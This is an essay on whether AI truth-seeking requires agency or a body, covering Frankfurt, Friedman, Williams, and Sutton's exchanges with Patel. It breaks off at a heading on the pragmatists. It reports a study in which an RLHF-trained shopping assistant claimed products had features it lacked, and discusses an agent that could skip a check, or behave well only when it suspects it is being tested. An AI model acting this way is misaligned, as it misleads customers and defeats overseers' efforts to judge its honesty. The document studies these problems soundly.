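# Does seeking the truth require agency and a body? The arguments about AI systems

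## What it could mean for a machine to seek the truth

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about what a machine would need to seek the truth. Current AI systems answer many factual questions correctly, but some writers hold that this falls short of truth-seeking, and that only an agent, something that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, can seek the truth. Others think a system with no goals would be more truthful than an agent, because it would have no reason to distort its answers.

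The dispute centres on two claims. The agency claim is that only an agent can seek the truth. The body claim is that a system must experience the consequences of its actions through a body in order to care about truth. The body claim is more demanding, and it could be false even if the agency claim is true. Suppose a program with no body searches archives, runs tests and reviews its mistakes because it values getting things right. That program would refute the body claim but not the agency claim, since it is an agent. Refuting the agency claim would require a system that seeks the truth without being an agent.

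### Four things under one name

People use "truth-seeking" to mean at least four different things. The examples of a thermometer, a weather model and a pair of detectives are enough to distinguish them.

A thermometer jammed at 20 degrees gives a true reading when the temperature happens to be 20. Producing a true sentence likewise requires no more than a lucky guess.

A system tracks the truth if its answers reliably vary with the facts, whatever goes on inside it. A working thermometer does this, because it would have given a different reading had the air been colder. A weather model does it over a much wider range, turning measurements of pressure and humidity into a probability of rain tomorrow. Neither understands anything. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, accept that an AI system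 that reliably tracks the truth can likewise yield justified outputs without understanding it. The political theorist Andrew Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, compares a chatbot to a compass, which helps a traveller find north by following the Earth's magnetic field. A chatbot follows patterns in text, and the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also completes a true sentence. But near the poles a compass becomes a bad guide to true north, and its needle looks no different. A model will similarly go wrong where the text and the facts disagree, often in prose as confident as when it is right.

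From here on, truth-seeking means doing things to find out what is true, such as asking, testing and looking again. The Cosmos Institute's essay on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, *AI doesn't seek truth, people do*, suggests that for Mill truth-seeking meant creating conditions in which we can discover and correct our errors. A weather model doesn't create such conditions. When its forecast is uncertain, it just reports the uncertainty, and meteorologists may decide to send up another balloon. The predictor being developed in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is meant to report uncertainty in the same way. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, it is to average across both and do nothing further. Fifty-fifty is the right answer on that evidence, but it won't change until somebody else runs an experiment.

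Two equally diligent detectives can have different motives. One works for the bonus that comes with a conviction, and the other would be ashamed to have got a case wrong. Their records may look the same for years. But if a letter later casts doubt on an old verdict, only the second detective reopens the case, because the first has already been paid. Caring about truth means valuing being right, so that error matters to the system itself and it works to correct it. Both detectives have a stake, meaning something to gain or lose, but the first detective's stake is in convictions, which usually but not always match the truth. The definition leaves open whether caring must also involve a feeling such as shame.

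### Agency comes in degrees

The agency claim concerns the step from the weather model to the detective, so it depends heavily on what counts as an agent. Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divide agency into three components. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that fits the preference. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Each is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it has all three. The weather model has some intelligence but almost no affordances and no preference between rain and sun, while the detective has a lot of all three components.

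Goal-directedness is the slipperiest component, and one of LawZero's examples repays working through. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) has no goal, on their account, if it learns by log likelihood, but it does have a preference if its designers put double weight on one category. Let a forecaster announce a probability *q* of rain. Log likelihood scores it log *q* if rain comes and log(1 − *q*) if the day stays dry. When the real chance of rain is *p*, the average score is

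*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

and this is highest at *q* = *p*. The forecaster does best by reporting the real chance. If rainy days count double, the first term becomes 2*p* log *q*, and the best report moves to *q* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*). At a real chance of 50 per cent the forecaster will now announce 67.

"Preference" seems too strong a word for this, because the biased forecaster predicts too much rain but does nothing to make rain fall. Still, the example shows how a system that only predicts can acquire a bias from the way its makers score it.

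In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton break agency into seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviours, deciding, planning, learning from failed expectations, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef scores low on this list, as does a robot vacuum cleaner. Programs that recognise handwritten digits or predict the shapes of proteins do not usually count as agents, because they only predict and categorise.

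The two accounts differ over learning. Chai and Railton make it part of agency, whereas LawZero treats it as part of intelligence and hopes to achieve it without goals. Anyone who starts from Chai and Railton's list will find it natural that inquiry and agency go together, partly because the list already counts learning as part of agency. Marchal and colleagues require less of a system's internal workings. Their "epistemic AI agent" pursues goals such as gaining knowledge and avoiding error without sustained human input, and its actions shape the information around it. They leave aside whether it has justified beliefs or cares about the truth.

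### What counts as a body

"Embodiment" is used at least as loosely. In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (2003), the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke found six notions of it in the literature. Distinguishing three grades of embodiment is enough to assess the claim that seeking the truth requires a body.

In the loosest sense, a system is embodied if it and its environment can change each other's state. A program in constant exchange with a network qualifies, but so does a piece of granite in the Antarctic, because the wind and the rock disturb each other. The researchers who proposed the definition gave the granite example themselves. A useful definition must require at least sensing and acting that affect each other. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024), which defends the body claim, counts a network router that learns from its traffic as embodied.

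A stricter notion requires a physical body with sensors and motors, which includes robots but excludes software. The shape of such a body can reduce how much its program has to compute. Ziemke describes a small wheeled robot with two microphones set as far apart as a cricket's ears. This spacing reduced the processing needed to respond to particular sound frequencies.

The strictest notion includes only living bodies. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called living systems autopoietic, or self-producing, because their processes continually regenerate the components that carry them out. Cars and ordinary robots do not make their own parts. A robot that must reach its charger before its battery runs down is hard to classify, because it can fail to keep itself going, but people built it and repair it.

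Anyone who says that AI needs a body therefore has to say which grade of embodiment they mean. A chatbot with a web browser already meets the loosest requirement, while current machines do not meet the strictest. Because the claim is about having something to lose, it is naturally read as a strong requirement that the system have a body that can be damaged and that it must maintain.

### How language models come to be

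Most of the recent argument is about large language models, and much of it depends on which part of their development a writer has in mind.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers (weights) to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this across an enormous collection of text. Anthropic lists the training data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, as publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. This stage corrects the model's predictions but doesn't involve acting on the world, since the text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

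The next stage, usually after some training on example answers, is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole responses and is rewarded for them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate responses, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the language model towards responses that rate highly. For tasks with checkable answers, a program instead checks whether the code passes its tests or the sum is right. Both methods involve action and feedback, because the reward depends on what the model did, but human ratings measure whether people approved of a response rather than whether it worked, which is what the program checks.

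Finally, developers and customers use the model as an agent by connecting it to a search engine, a programming environment or a computer's screen. Each result comes back as new input that can change the next step, so in a plain sense the model acts and looks again. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 on searching, operating computers and coordinating several agents. But the weights usually stay fixed during use, so a lesson from a failed search lasts only as long as the task unless the system keeps notes or developers use the record in later training.

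Many of the arguments about truth and language models address only text prediction. But according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that improvements increasingly come from refinements made after the initial training. An argument about text prediction may still hold after these later stages, but someone has to show that it does. Fornasiere and colleagues themselves say that a model of human text has no goals as a predictor but can easily acquire them from reinforcement learning, instruction tuning (training it to follow instructions), or the software that developers wrap around it.

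### Often right, and indifferent

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described people who may say true things without caring whether they are true. He discusses a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge, had just had her tonsils out and told him that she felt like a dog that has been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Pascal did feel bad, so she was not lying, but the Wittgenstein of the story faulted her for "not even trying" to get the description right.

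For Frankfurt, the essence of bullshit is this indifference to how things really are. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter ignores it and so may say something true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy but is still wrong because of how it was made.

In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied the concept of bullshit to ChatGPT. They argue that it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they follow from its design, and it is designed to produce text that passes for human writing. ChatGPT is right more often than chance, but this does not show a concern for truth, because true sentences are often likely ones. They are sure only that the output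 is "soft" bullshit, speech without concern for truth. "Hard" bullshit is also meant to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, so attributing it to ChatGPT requires deciding whether a chatbot can have intentions.

Routledge replies that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive. Someone rehearsing lines for a play is also indifferent to their truth, but nobody calls that bullshit. He adds that a system that tracks truth, even as indirectly as a compass tracks north, is not indifferent to it. But Hicks, Humphries and Slater's charge is about caring, so they can accept that a compass works and still hold that it does not care about north. Their argument by cases has a different weakness, because its second half describes only the prediction of text. If a model was also trained on checkable results, its rewards depended on being right. It may still be in the position of the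 detective with the bonus, but part of its training was aimed at correctness.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) criticizes RLHF, which is a better target. It argues that human ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so truth "carries no gradient", meaning that making an answer truer does not raise its reward. This is too strong as a general claim, because raters who notice a false answer will often mark it down. It is most plausible where raters cannot check the answer.

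In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues measure a model's indifference to the truth. They estimate its belief in a statement, *p*, from the probability it gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question, and record whether it goes on to claim that the statement is true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. The index is 1 if the model's claims bear no relation to its beliefs, and 0 if it consistently claims what it believes or consistently claims the opposite. It therefore separates bullshit from lying, as Frankfurt does. Honest mistakes do not raise the index, since a model with false beliefs may report them faithfully.

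One of their experiments tested a shopping assistant, built on the small open model Llama-3-8b, in situations where the truth might disappoint the customer. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed 20.9 per cent of the time before RLHF that the product had the feature, and 84.5 per cent of the time afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The figures are weak evidence of how often current assistants mislead people, because the models were small and are now old, the training rewarded immediate user satisfaction, and the probability a model assigns to a multiple-choice answer is a rough measure of belief. But they show that a model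 can keep information about what is true while its statements stop following that information.

### Five positions and four questions

The simplest argument that seeking the truth requires agency is that inquiry is an activity, and only agents act. Chai and Railton write, "Inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry." A related argument is that a system can learn to grasp the truth only by pursuing goals and encountering results that may be unfavourable. Those who think a body is also necessary add that these results must matter to the system, which they think requires a body with something at stake.

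Some philosophers, however, think that training alone can give a model a standard of truth that its answers can meet or fail to meet. LawZero's researchers go further and treat the absence of goals as an advantage. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio bases this kind of AI on a theoretical scientist who tries to understand the data and doesn't plan experiments.

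Four questions divide these positions, and each is at least partly open to evidence:

- Can a system learn cause and effect without acting? An intervention sets a variable by acting on it, where an observer only watches what value it takes. If causes show themselves only to those who intervene, a pure predictor will hit a limit.
- Do consequences teach a system what is true, or what pays? Feedback made the shopping assistant worse, and a failed software test can make a programmer better.
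- Does a body add anything that a software agent lacks? The body claim needs a yes here, and the agency claim can do without one.
- Can a strong predictor stay free of goals? If goals creep in as predictors improve, then LawZero's system may not be possible to build, whatever its merits would have been.

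## The argument that inquiry is something only agents do

The shortest case for the agency claim needs no facts about AI systems. It rests on what it is to seek something:

1. Seeking the truth is an activity with an aim, which is to find the answer to some question.
2. Anything that has an aim and acts on it is an agent.
3. Therefore anything that seeks the truth is an agent.

Both premises sound obviously true, but the conclusion follows only if "aim" means the same thing in each, and its meaning can easily shift. The conclusion is also narrower than people sometimes suppose, because it is possible to have the truth without seeking it.

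### Going through the motions

In *Inquiry and Belief*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2019) argues that inquiring takes more than actions such as knocking on doors, looking things up and drawing inferences. A detective who wants to know who robbed a bank drives to a suspect's house and knocks, but people also drive to houses and knock when visiting friends. An actor preparing for a role could shadow the detective through the whole case without caring who robbed the bank.

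Her sharper examples feature Inspector Morse, the fictional Oxford detective. Someone has shot a doctor through her window. In the ordinary version, Morse searches the scene, talks to witnesses and solves the crime. In another version, Morse is the killer and carries out the same investigation so that nobody will suspect him. In the last version, Morse is innocent, but he puts on the same show because an old enemy has planted false memories of the killing in his mind. Only the ordinary Morse is trying to find out who did it. The other two aren't curious because they believe they already know, even though the one with false memories is wrong.

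The ordinary Morse has what Friedman calls an interrogative attitude, and they do not. This is a state, such as curiosity or wondering, that has a question as its object and aims to resolve it. She does not require the attitude to be a desire to know, partly because very simple creatures inquire and may have no thoughts about their own knowledge. People can also be curious about something they do not want to find out, such as the contents of a box when learning them would be fatal. She does not require an inquirer to move about either, since Descartes was inquiring when he reasoned his way to his own existence. A group, such as a police force, can also be an inquirer.

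This supports the premise that seeking has an aim about as well as a conceptual argument can. The definition of truth-seeking already includes an aim, and the Morse cases give a reason for including it. The cases also cast doubt on the converse claim, that agency is a form of inquiry, made by Chai and Railton, who argue that agents act on expectations which the outcome may contradict, so every action is also an experiment. The guilty Morse's actions can surprise him too, and he may learn a good deal about what the witnesses saw, but he still isn't inquiring into who killed the doctor.

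### What kind of aim makes an agent

An aim has to be more than a function. Pupils widen in dim light because this lets in more light and improves vision, and natural selection favored it. If having a function amounted to having an aim, a pupil would have an aim and act on it, and by premise 2 it would be an agent, which is absurd.

Reading "aim" as a conscious intention would be too strict. Premise 2 would be safe, because anything that intends to find something out and acts on that intention is plainly an agent. But premise 1 would become doubtful, because the very simple creatures on Friedman's list of inquirers probably don't intend to find anything out.

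The same choice arises in David Velleman's essay "On the Aim of Belief" (2000). *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief*, a handout for a 2011 Harvard course, reconstructs his view. To accept a claim, in Velleman's sense, is to regard it as true. People do this when they believe a claim, but also when they assume it for the sake of argument or pretend, as when a child playing at being an elephant treats a chair as a pail of water. In belief, unlike pretence, a person aims to accept the claim only if it is true. According to the handout, Velleman allows two ways of having this aim. A person may intend to accept only truths, or may contain a cognitive system that evolution, education or training has shaped to accept only truths. He needs the second because people form most of their beliefs automatically.

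So a belief can "aim" at truth while nobody is trying to do anything. This is compatible with Velleman's explanation of belief, but it undermines any attempt to use that aim to show that seeking the truth requires agency. An aim that belongs only to a subsystem is no more evidence of an agent than the function of the eye's pupil is.

Both premises are plausible on a middle reading. A rat that smells food tries one tunnel, then another, and stops when it finds the source. It has a goal, keeps some track of where it has been, and picks its next move accordingly. That is enough for modest kinds of search and agency.

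Truth-seeking and agency also seem to increase together. Suppose a weather service installs a rule that launches an extra balloon whenever its forecasts disagree by more than a set amount. The rule collects evidence in response to uncertainty, but it is hardly more sophisticated than a motion-sensitive light switch, to which Chai and Railton grant very little agency. Suppose the service then replaces the rule with a program that compares launch sites, estimates how much each launch would reduce the uncertainty, and weighs that against the price of a balloon. The program comes closer to seeking the truth because it represents its options, values them and chooses among them, and these same abilities bring it closer to being an agent. It is hard to construct a case in which the truth-seeking becomes more sophisticated and the agency does not. Someone who wants a predictor without goals can accept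 all this, since such a predictor leaves the search for new evidence to others.

### Deciding what to look into

Inquirers also have to choose what to ignore. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* ("zetetic" means "related to inquiry"), Friedman (2020) imagines spending an hour outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. She could learn a lot in that hour by watching the street or working out the implications of what she already knows, but to get the count right she has to pass up nearly all of it.

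Her rule for such cases is that anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to do what is necessary to figure it out. Under mainstream theories of knowledge, people are always permitted to come to know whatever they are in a position to know. The two rules conflict during that hour, because the rule of inquiry forbids her to pick up knowledge that the ordinary rule permits.

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Bernard Williams (2002) points out that people constantly face the same choice of whether to bother finding out the truth, though nobody faces the question "Shall I believe the truth?" Finding out takes time and energy, uses up opportunities and is occasionally dangerous. Williams calls this an investigative investment, and Accuracy is his name for the virtue that leads people to make it instead of settling for "any belief-shaped thing" that comes to mind. Accuracy depends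 partly on the investigator's methods, which must tend to produce true beliefs, and partly on the investigator's will, above all in resisting wishful thinking, self-deception and laziness about checking. An artificial satellite also gathers and transmits information reliably, but for Williams reliability is a virtue only where there are temptations to overcome.

Some of this applies easily to machines. A software agent limited to a hundred searches must decide which facts are worth a search. The inner obstacles apply less easily. A satellite observing an ice sheet has no wish to find it intact, so it has nothing to resist. One can conclude either that it lacks a virtue or that it doesn't need one.

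In *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, Falbo (2023) replies to Friedman that the norms of inquiry are practical and not distinctively epistemic. If that is right, a system could meet or miss the standards for belief without conducting any inquiries. If instead the rules for acquiring knowledge are all rules of inquiry, only inquirers are subject to them, and the agency claim extends from seeking the truth to knowing it.

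Friedman takes her rule to be epistemic because people get from ignorance to knowledge by following it. But suppose she had stopped counting the windows and watched the crowd instead. She would have failed at her task, yet every belief she formed about the crowd might have been well founded. Her failure therefore looks practical rather than epistemic, which favours Falbo's view.

### The sleeper and the bell

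A church bell wakes a sleeping woman, and she believes that a bell is ringing. She had asked no question and done nothing to find out, but her belief is true, and she would not have formed it if the bell had been silent. Most people would say that she knows a bell is ringing. She then wonders what time it is, counts the remaining strokes, suspects that she slept through the first few and reaches for her phone. Her inquiry begins when she wonders about the time, after she already knows that a bell is ringing.

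According to Williams, such plain perceptual beliefs arise when the situation acts on a person's senses and command of language, causing a disposition to say that things are so. People act, for example by looking again, when the resulting belief conflicts with another belief or with what competent people tell them. Velleman also accepts the point. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, he and Nishi Shah observe that belief cannot require a literal aim, because many beliefs come from processes, such as perception, that don't involve the believer's goals.

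The argument from inquiry therefore supports only the claim that seeking the truth requires agency. To show that knowing the truth also requires agency, it would need the further premise that whatever knows something has sought it, and the sleeper is a counterexample to that premise. Tracking the truth does not require agency either, since a thermometer tracks the temperature without being an agent.

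A defender might answer that the sleeper is still an agent, because she can recognise a bell only after a childhood spent turning towards noises and walking over to see what made them. That may be true, but it is a theory about how creatures acquire the ability to know things. It has to be supported by evidence from psychology and machine learning, not by an analysis of the word "seek".

Another reply starts from Friedman's view that believing an answer means treating the question as settled, and that merely having a degree of confidence in the answer cannot amount to this. One could add that a question can be settled only for something capable of having it open. The sleeper meets this condition because she could have wondered about the bell, even though she didn't. A system that only assigns probabilities would not meet it, and so would have no beliefs in this sense, even if its probabilities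 still followed the facts closely.

### Is believing something we do?

If forming a belief were itself an act, the sleeper would have done something after all, and every believer would be an agent. The usual objection is that people cannot believe things at will. Someone offered a fortune to believe that Clark Gable is president of the United States could not do it, however sincerely they tried.

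In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), Williams argued that the inability to believe at will, unlike the inability to blush at will, is not just a quirk of human psychology. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), another handout from the Harvard course, quotes the central passage and divides it into two arguments. The first concerns the moment before the choice. If people could acquire a belief at will, they would know that they could acquire it whether or not it was true. But a belief purports to represent reality, and it is unclear how anyone could see a state chosen without regard to truth as a belief. The second argument is that, after the choice, nobody could hold the claim true while knowing that they had simply chosen to hold it. They could therefore never recognise a case in which they had succeeded, and Williams doubted that anyone could know they had such an ability.

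The argument about what happens afterwards has a gap. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* points out that people know they can forget things, although nobody can identify a particular fact they have forgotten without remembering it. In *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, Roeber grants that the impossibility of believing at will is close to orthodoxy, but argues that none of the standard objections rules out believing at will when the evidence for and against a claim is evenly balanced. Even if he is right, his argument covers only a narrow class of beliefs.

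Everyone agrees that people can influence their beliefs indirectly. Pascal advised unbelievers to keep company with believers and go to mass. More simply, someone who wants to believe that the lights are on can choose to switch them on, and the belief then follows without any further decision.

Ernest Sosa, the best-known defender of epistemic agency, locates it in judgement, the act of affirming something in an attempt to get it right. He sets out this view in "Epistemic Agency" (2013) and the book *Judgment and Agency* (2015), and does not claim that people choose their perceptual beliefs. In his example of an eye test, he loses confidence as the letters shrink and starts to guess, yet year after year the guesses turn out to be correct. Sosa is willing to see a low grade of knowledge in these reliable guesses, but he does not count them as judgements, because someone making a judgement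 affirms only when affirming seems reliable enough.

Hilary Kornblith's *On Reflection* (2012) opposes the idea that stepping back to examine a belief involves a special kind of agency. It argues that when people reflect, mental processes weigh the evidence and produce a conclusion, which people no more choose than they choose what they see. Reflection is also not especially reliable. In one well-known experiment, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the right and then explained the choice by its quality. The idea also leads to a regress, because if people must examine a belief before it counts as their own doing, they must then examine the belief that this examination produces, and so on.

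Kornblith seems right about believing. In Sosa's eye test, the patient decides whether to answer now, look harder or say "I can't tell". These are real choices with consequences, but they concern conducting an inquiry and reporting its result rather than believing, so premise 1 already covers them. Sosa's low grade of knowledge also needs no act of judgement. His argument therefore does not show that agency is necessary for tracking the truth, or even for every kind of knowing.

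Williams himself went further in "Deciding to Believe". According to *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1*, he imagined a machine that reports its internal states, which can be true or false and rest on evidence. The machine has no will, so it cannot choose to assert something other than what it holds. Williams would credit it with a kind of knowledge but not with beliefs, though most people would expect knowledge to be more demanding than belief. Although he did more than any other philosopher to show that people cannot believe at will, he thought that only something with a will can have beliefs, since a believer must be able to keep quiet or lie.

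Today's chatbots do not fit his description neatly. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues tested often asserted things that its own estimates did not support, and Williams would have asked whether it chose to do so.

### Judging AI systems by what they do

Marchal and colleagues avoid the dispute about belief by using a broad sense of "epistemic agency". In the narrow sense, which they take from the philosophers Hanna Gunn and Michael Lynch, it means changing one's own mind on purpose, for instance by questioning one's beliefs to understand something better. Whether AI systems have this narrow kind of agency is controversial, because some scholars deny that they have justified beliefs at all. The broad sense also includes changing what other people know or how they evaluate evidence. Marchal and colleagues use it because, they argue, the effect that AI systems have on people and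 on one another is what matters for ethics and safety. They therefore define an epistemic AI agent by the goals it pursues on its own and its influence on people's information, not by its beliefs.

The definition suits that purpose, but it fits truth-seeking only loosely. A program that worked out why a bridge had collapsed and told nobody would be seeking the truth, but it would not meet the definition because it would shape no one's information. The paper's list of roles for epistemic agents includes influencers. In one of its examples, a human creator gives an agent a worldview, which the agent spreads through thousands of personal conversations. The agent shapes what people believe, but nothing in the example shows it trying to find anything out.

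A critic who thinks inquiry requires more than behaviour can point to the guilty Morse, who works without supervision, gathers evidence and changes what his colleagues think, but is not inquiring. The definition's requirement of epistemic *goals* partly answers this objection, because the guilty Morse's goal is to stay out of prison. The problem remains, though, because an observer now has to tell from a system's conduct which goal it has.

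One answer is to look at more of the system's behaviour, including what it would do in other circumstances. If Morse were alone with a fingerprint that would identify the killer, the ordinary Morse would have it analysed, while the guilty Morse would wipe it off. Developers could set a similar test for an AI research agent by giving it an easy check that might overturn its draft conclusion, in a setting where skipping the check would not hurt its score. An agent that is trying to answer the question has a reason to run the check, while one that is trying to produce a convincing report has a reason to skip it. Developers can run this test without settling whether the agent has beliefs. However, the test depends on the agent not noticing it, because a guilty Morse who suspected a hidden camera would have the fingerprint analysed too.

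The critic may still object that the agent feels no curiosity. Friedman's account supports this objection less than the Morse cases suggest, because it counts simple creatures and police forces as inquirers, and nobody supposes that a police force feels curiosity beyond what its officers feel. The account requires a state directed at resolving a question. A coding agent trying to find out why a program crashes plausibly has one, at least in a thin sense, if it chooses each step for its bearing on the question and stops when it has the answer. It doesn't matter that the question came from a user, since Morse is also given his questions by others, over the telephone.

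Such an agent would be an inquirer, but so is a detective who investigates a case for the bonus. No argument about the nature of inquiry can settle whether the agent also cares about being right.

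## The argument that truth needs goals and feedback

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for pioneering reinforcement learning, thinks that a system without a goal has nothing to be right or wrong about. He made this argument against large language models in September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Because the argument is about learning and not the meaning of "seek", it could in principle apply even to the woman woken by the bell. If Sutton is right, she can recognise a bell only because she has spent her life pursuing things she wants and finding out what happens.

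### No right thing to say

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that learns as it goes along needs some way to tell whether what it just did was right.
2. An action is right if it serves a goal.
3. A language model has no goal. It has only learned what people said in various situations.
4. So there is no right thing for it to say, and it has nothing to learn from.

Sutton also argues that a trained language model has no prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth and the model has no standard for what counts as the right answer. He calls this standard "ground truth". He is responding to the many AI researchers who regard a trained language model as a stock of prior knowledge from which learning by trial and error can start.

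The second premise is about success, which is different from truth. Sutton says that in reinforcement learning "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward", and that the reward can be anything, such as winning at chess or finding nuts. By that definition, the right thing for a salesman on commission to say may be false.

But Sutton gives a second standard in the same answer. A system that models the world predicts what will happen and then sees what happens, and this comparison also supplies ground truth. This standard really is truth, but it no longer involves a goal. Anyone can check a tide table against the sea every day, even though the table has no goals. Later in the interview, Sutton says that an agent learns its model of the world from everything it senses, with reward as only a small part. He has therefore given two arguments, one for goals and one for feedback, and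 the second is much stronger.

Sutton argued that a language model doesn't get that feedback, because it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and nothing surprises it. Patel objected that anyone can ask a chatbot how a user is likely to reply. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but he didn't count the answer as a real prediction, because the model would not change if the user said something else. Patel then asked whether a model does exactly this when it predicts the next token and updates on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, whereas a prediction about the world is about what happens in response.

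Distinguishing training from use resolves much of this disagreement. In training, the penalty for each token is its surprisal, −log of the probability the model gave it, and the weights change in response. This penalty depends partly on events in the world that the text records. To predict the number after "the final score was", or the next line in a weather station's log, a model has to predict the result of a match or the weather. In use, the weights usually stay fixed, and Sutton's description fits much better. Patel pointed out that a model can still notice halfway through a problem that its approach is failing and start again. But if an assistant starts each session with the same misconception, someone has to correct it each time.

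Sutton's best reason for wanting more than this is what he calls the big world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent can only model it roughly, and has to keep adjusting its model to the part of the world it is in. For example, no training set contains the preferences of the client an assistant will work for next year.

### Patel's second thoughts

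About a week later Patel returned to the subject in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He now argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous, because learning to predict text is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The comparison holds up less well when the two are written out. Suppose a phrase continues with "heads" 60 per cent of the time and "tails" the rest, and let *h* be the probability that the model gives to "heads". A model that picks a word and earns 1 for a match has an expected reward of

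0.6*h* + 0.4(1 − *h*),

which is highest at *h* = 1, so it learns always to say "heads". Text training instead scores the model as the rain forecaster was scored, by log likelihood, so its best *h* is 0.6. The model trained for reward becomes certain about something uncertain, and the imitator learns the correct odds. Both get feedback, but in neither case does the model's choice alter what it sees next, which is the part that matters to Sutton.

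Patel's more persuasive point is that a model of what people write helps a system learn from real tests afterwards, whatever the first stage of training is called. This is clearly true. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train such models to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write whole working applications. A model starting from nothing would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would almost never get a reward to learn from. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began with human games and still became superhuman. Its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing itself and was stronger, so the human games were unnecessary but did no great harm.

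He also concedes to Sutton that current models do not learn on the job, need far more data than an animal does, and depend on people to supply it. He adds that a model rewarded only for the final outcome learns on the order of one bit from an episode that may run to tens of thousands of tokens, while animals learn from everything they perceive along the way. This is a weakness in current training, but it does not support the claim that truth needs goals, because if most learning comes from observation, reward supplies little of what a creature knows.

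### The exemption for mathematics

In the interview, Patel asked why the method that had worked for Olympiad problems would not work elsewhere, since those models seemed to have the goal of getting the answer right. Sutton replied that mathematics differs from the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions. In mathematics, he said, working out what follows from assumptions is computation, much like ordinary planning, and a system can have the goal of finding a proof.

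This exemption is a larger concession than it seems, because it implies that a language model can have a goal and a ground truth once somebody has connected it to a proof checker. The goal explains why the system looks for a proof, but the proof's validity doesn't depend on anybody's goals. Other fields have checkers too. In programming, for example, running a program shows whether it crashes, regardless of what its author hoped.

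By 2026 Sutton was saying something close to this himself. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a speech in which he divided discovery into variation (producing different options), evaluation (testing them) and selective retention (keeping what works). Ordinary generative AI produces variations but cannot tell which are good, so a valuable novelty "flickers away and is lost". The evaluation can come from people choosing among several images, or from a clear goal such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs. Sutton listed AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and the programming agent Claude Code among the systems already capable of true discovery. He had asked for a goal in 2025, whereas a year later he asked for evaluation and allowed it to come from outside the system.

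His complaint about language models has also become more specific. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he asked what keeps a system's knowledge correct. He answered that people check a language model's knowledge during the later stages of training and then freeze it. He wants a mind that keeps changing and keeps itself in order. He also called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

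On the same podcast he explained the exemption for mathematics and board games by saying that people already know the model. The rules of Go fix what each move does, and the proof language Lean does the same for each step of a proof. He said he had not seen a system that learned its model and then planned with it. This is wrong as stated, because DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of Go and of Atari games and planned with it. Javed, a former student of Sutton's, immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the system had discovered for itself. The two men founded a company, Oak Lab, in July 2026 to build agents that learn from experience as they run. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the venture as in its earliest stages, so it has done little yet to test the theory.

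This argument does not require a robot. Sutton told Sequoia's hosts that a machine that learned from experience could operate entirely on the internet, routing packets of data and improving as it did so. He therefore supports the claim that seeking the truth requires agency, but not the claim that it requires a body.

### The pragmatists

Sutton calls himself a classicist rather than a contrarian because he looks to what people have long thought about the mind. The philosophers whose views are closest to his are the American pragmatists, who tied belief to action but disagreed with each other about what that meant for truth.

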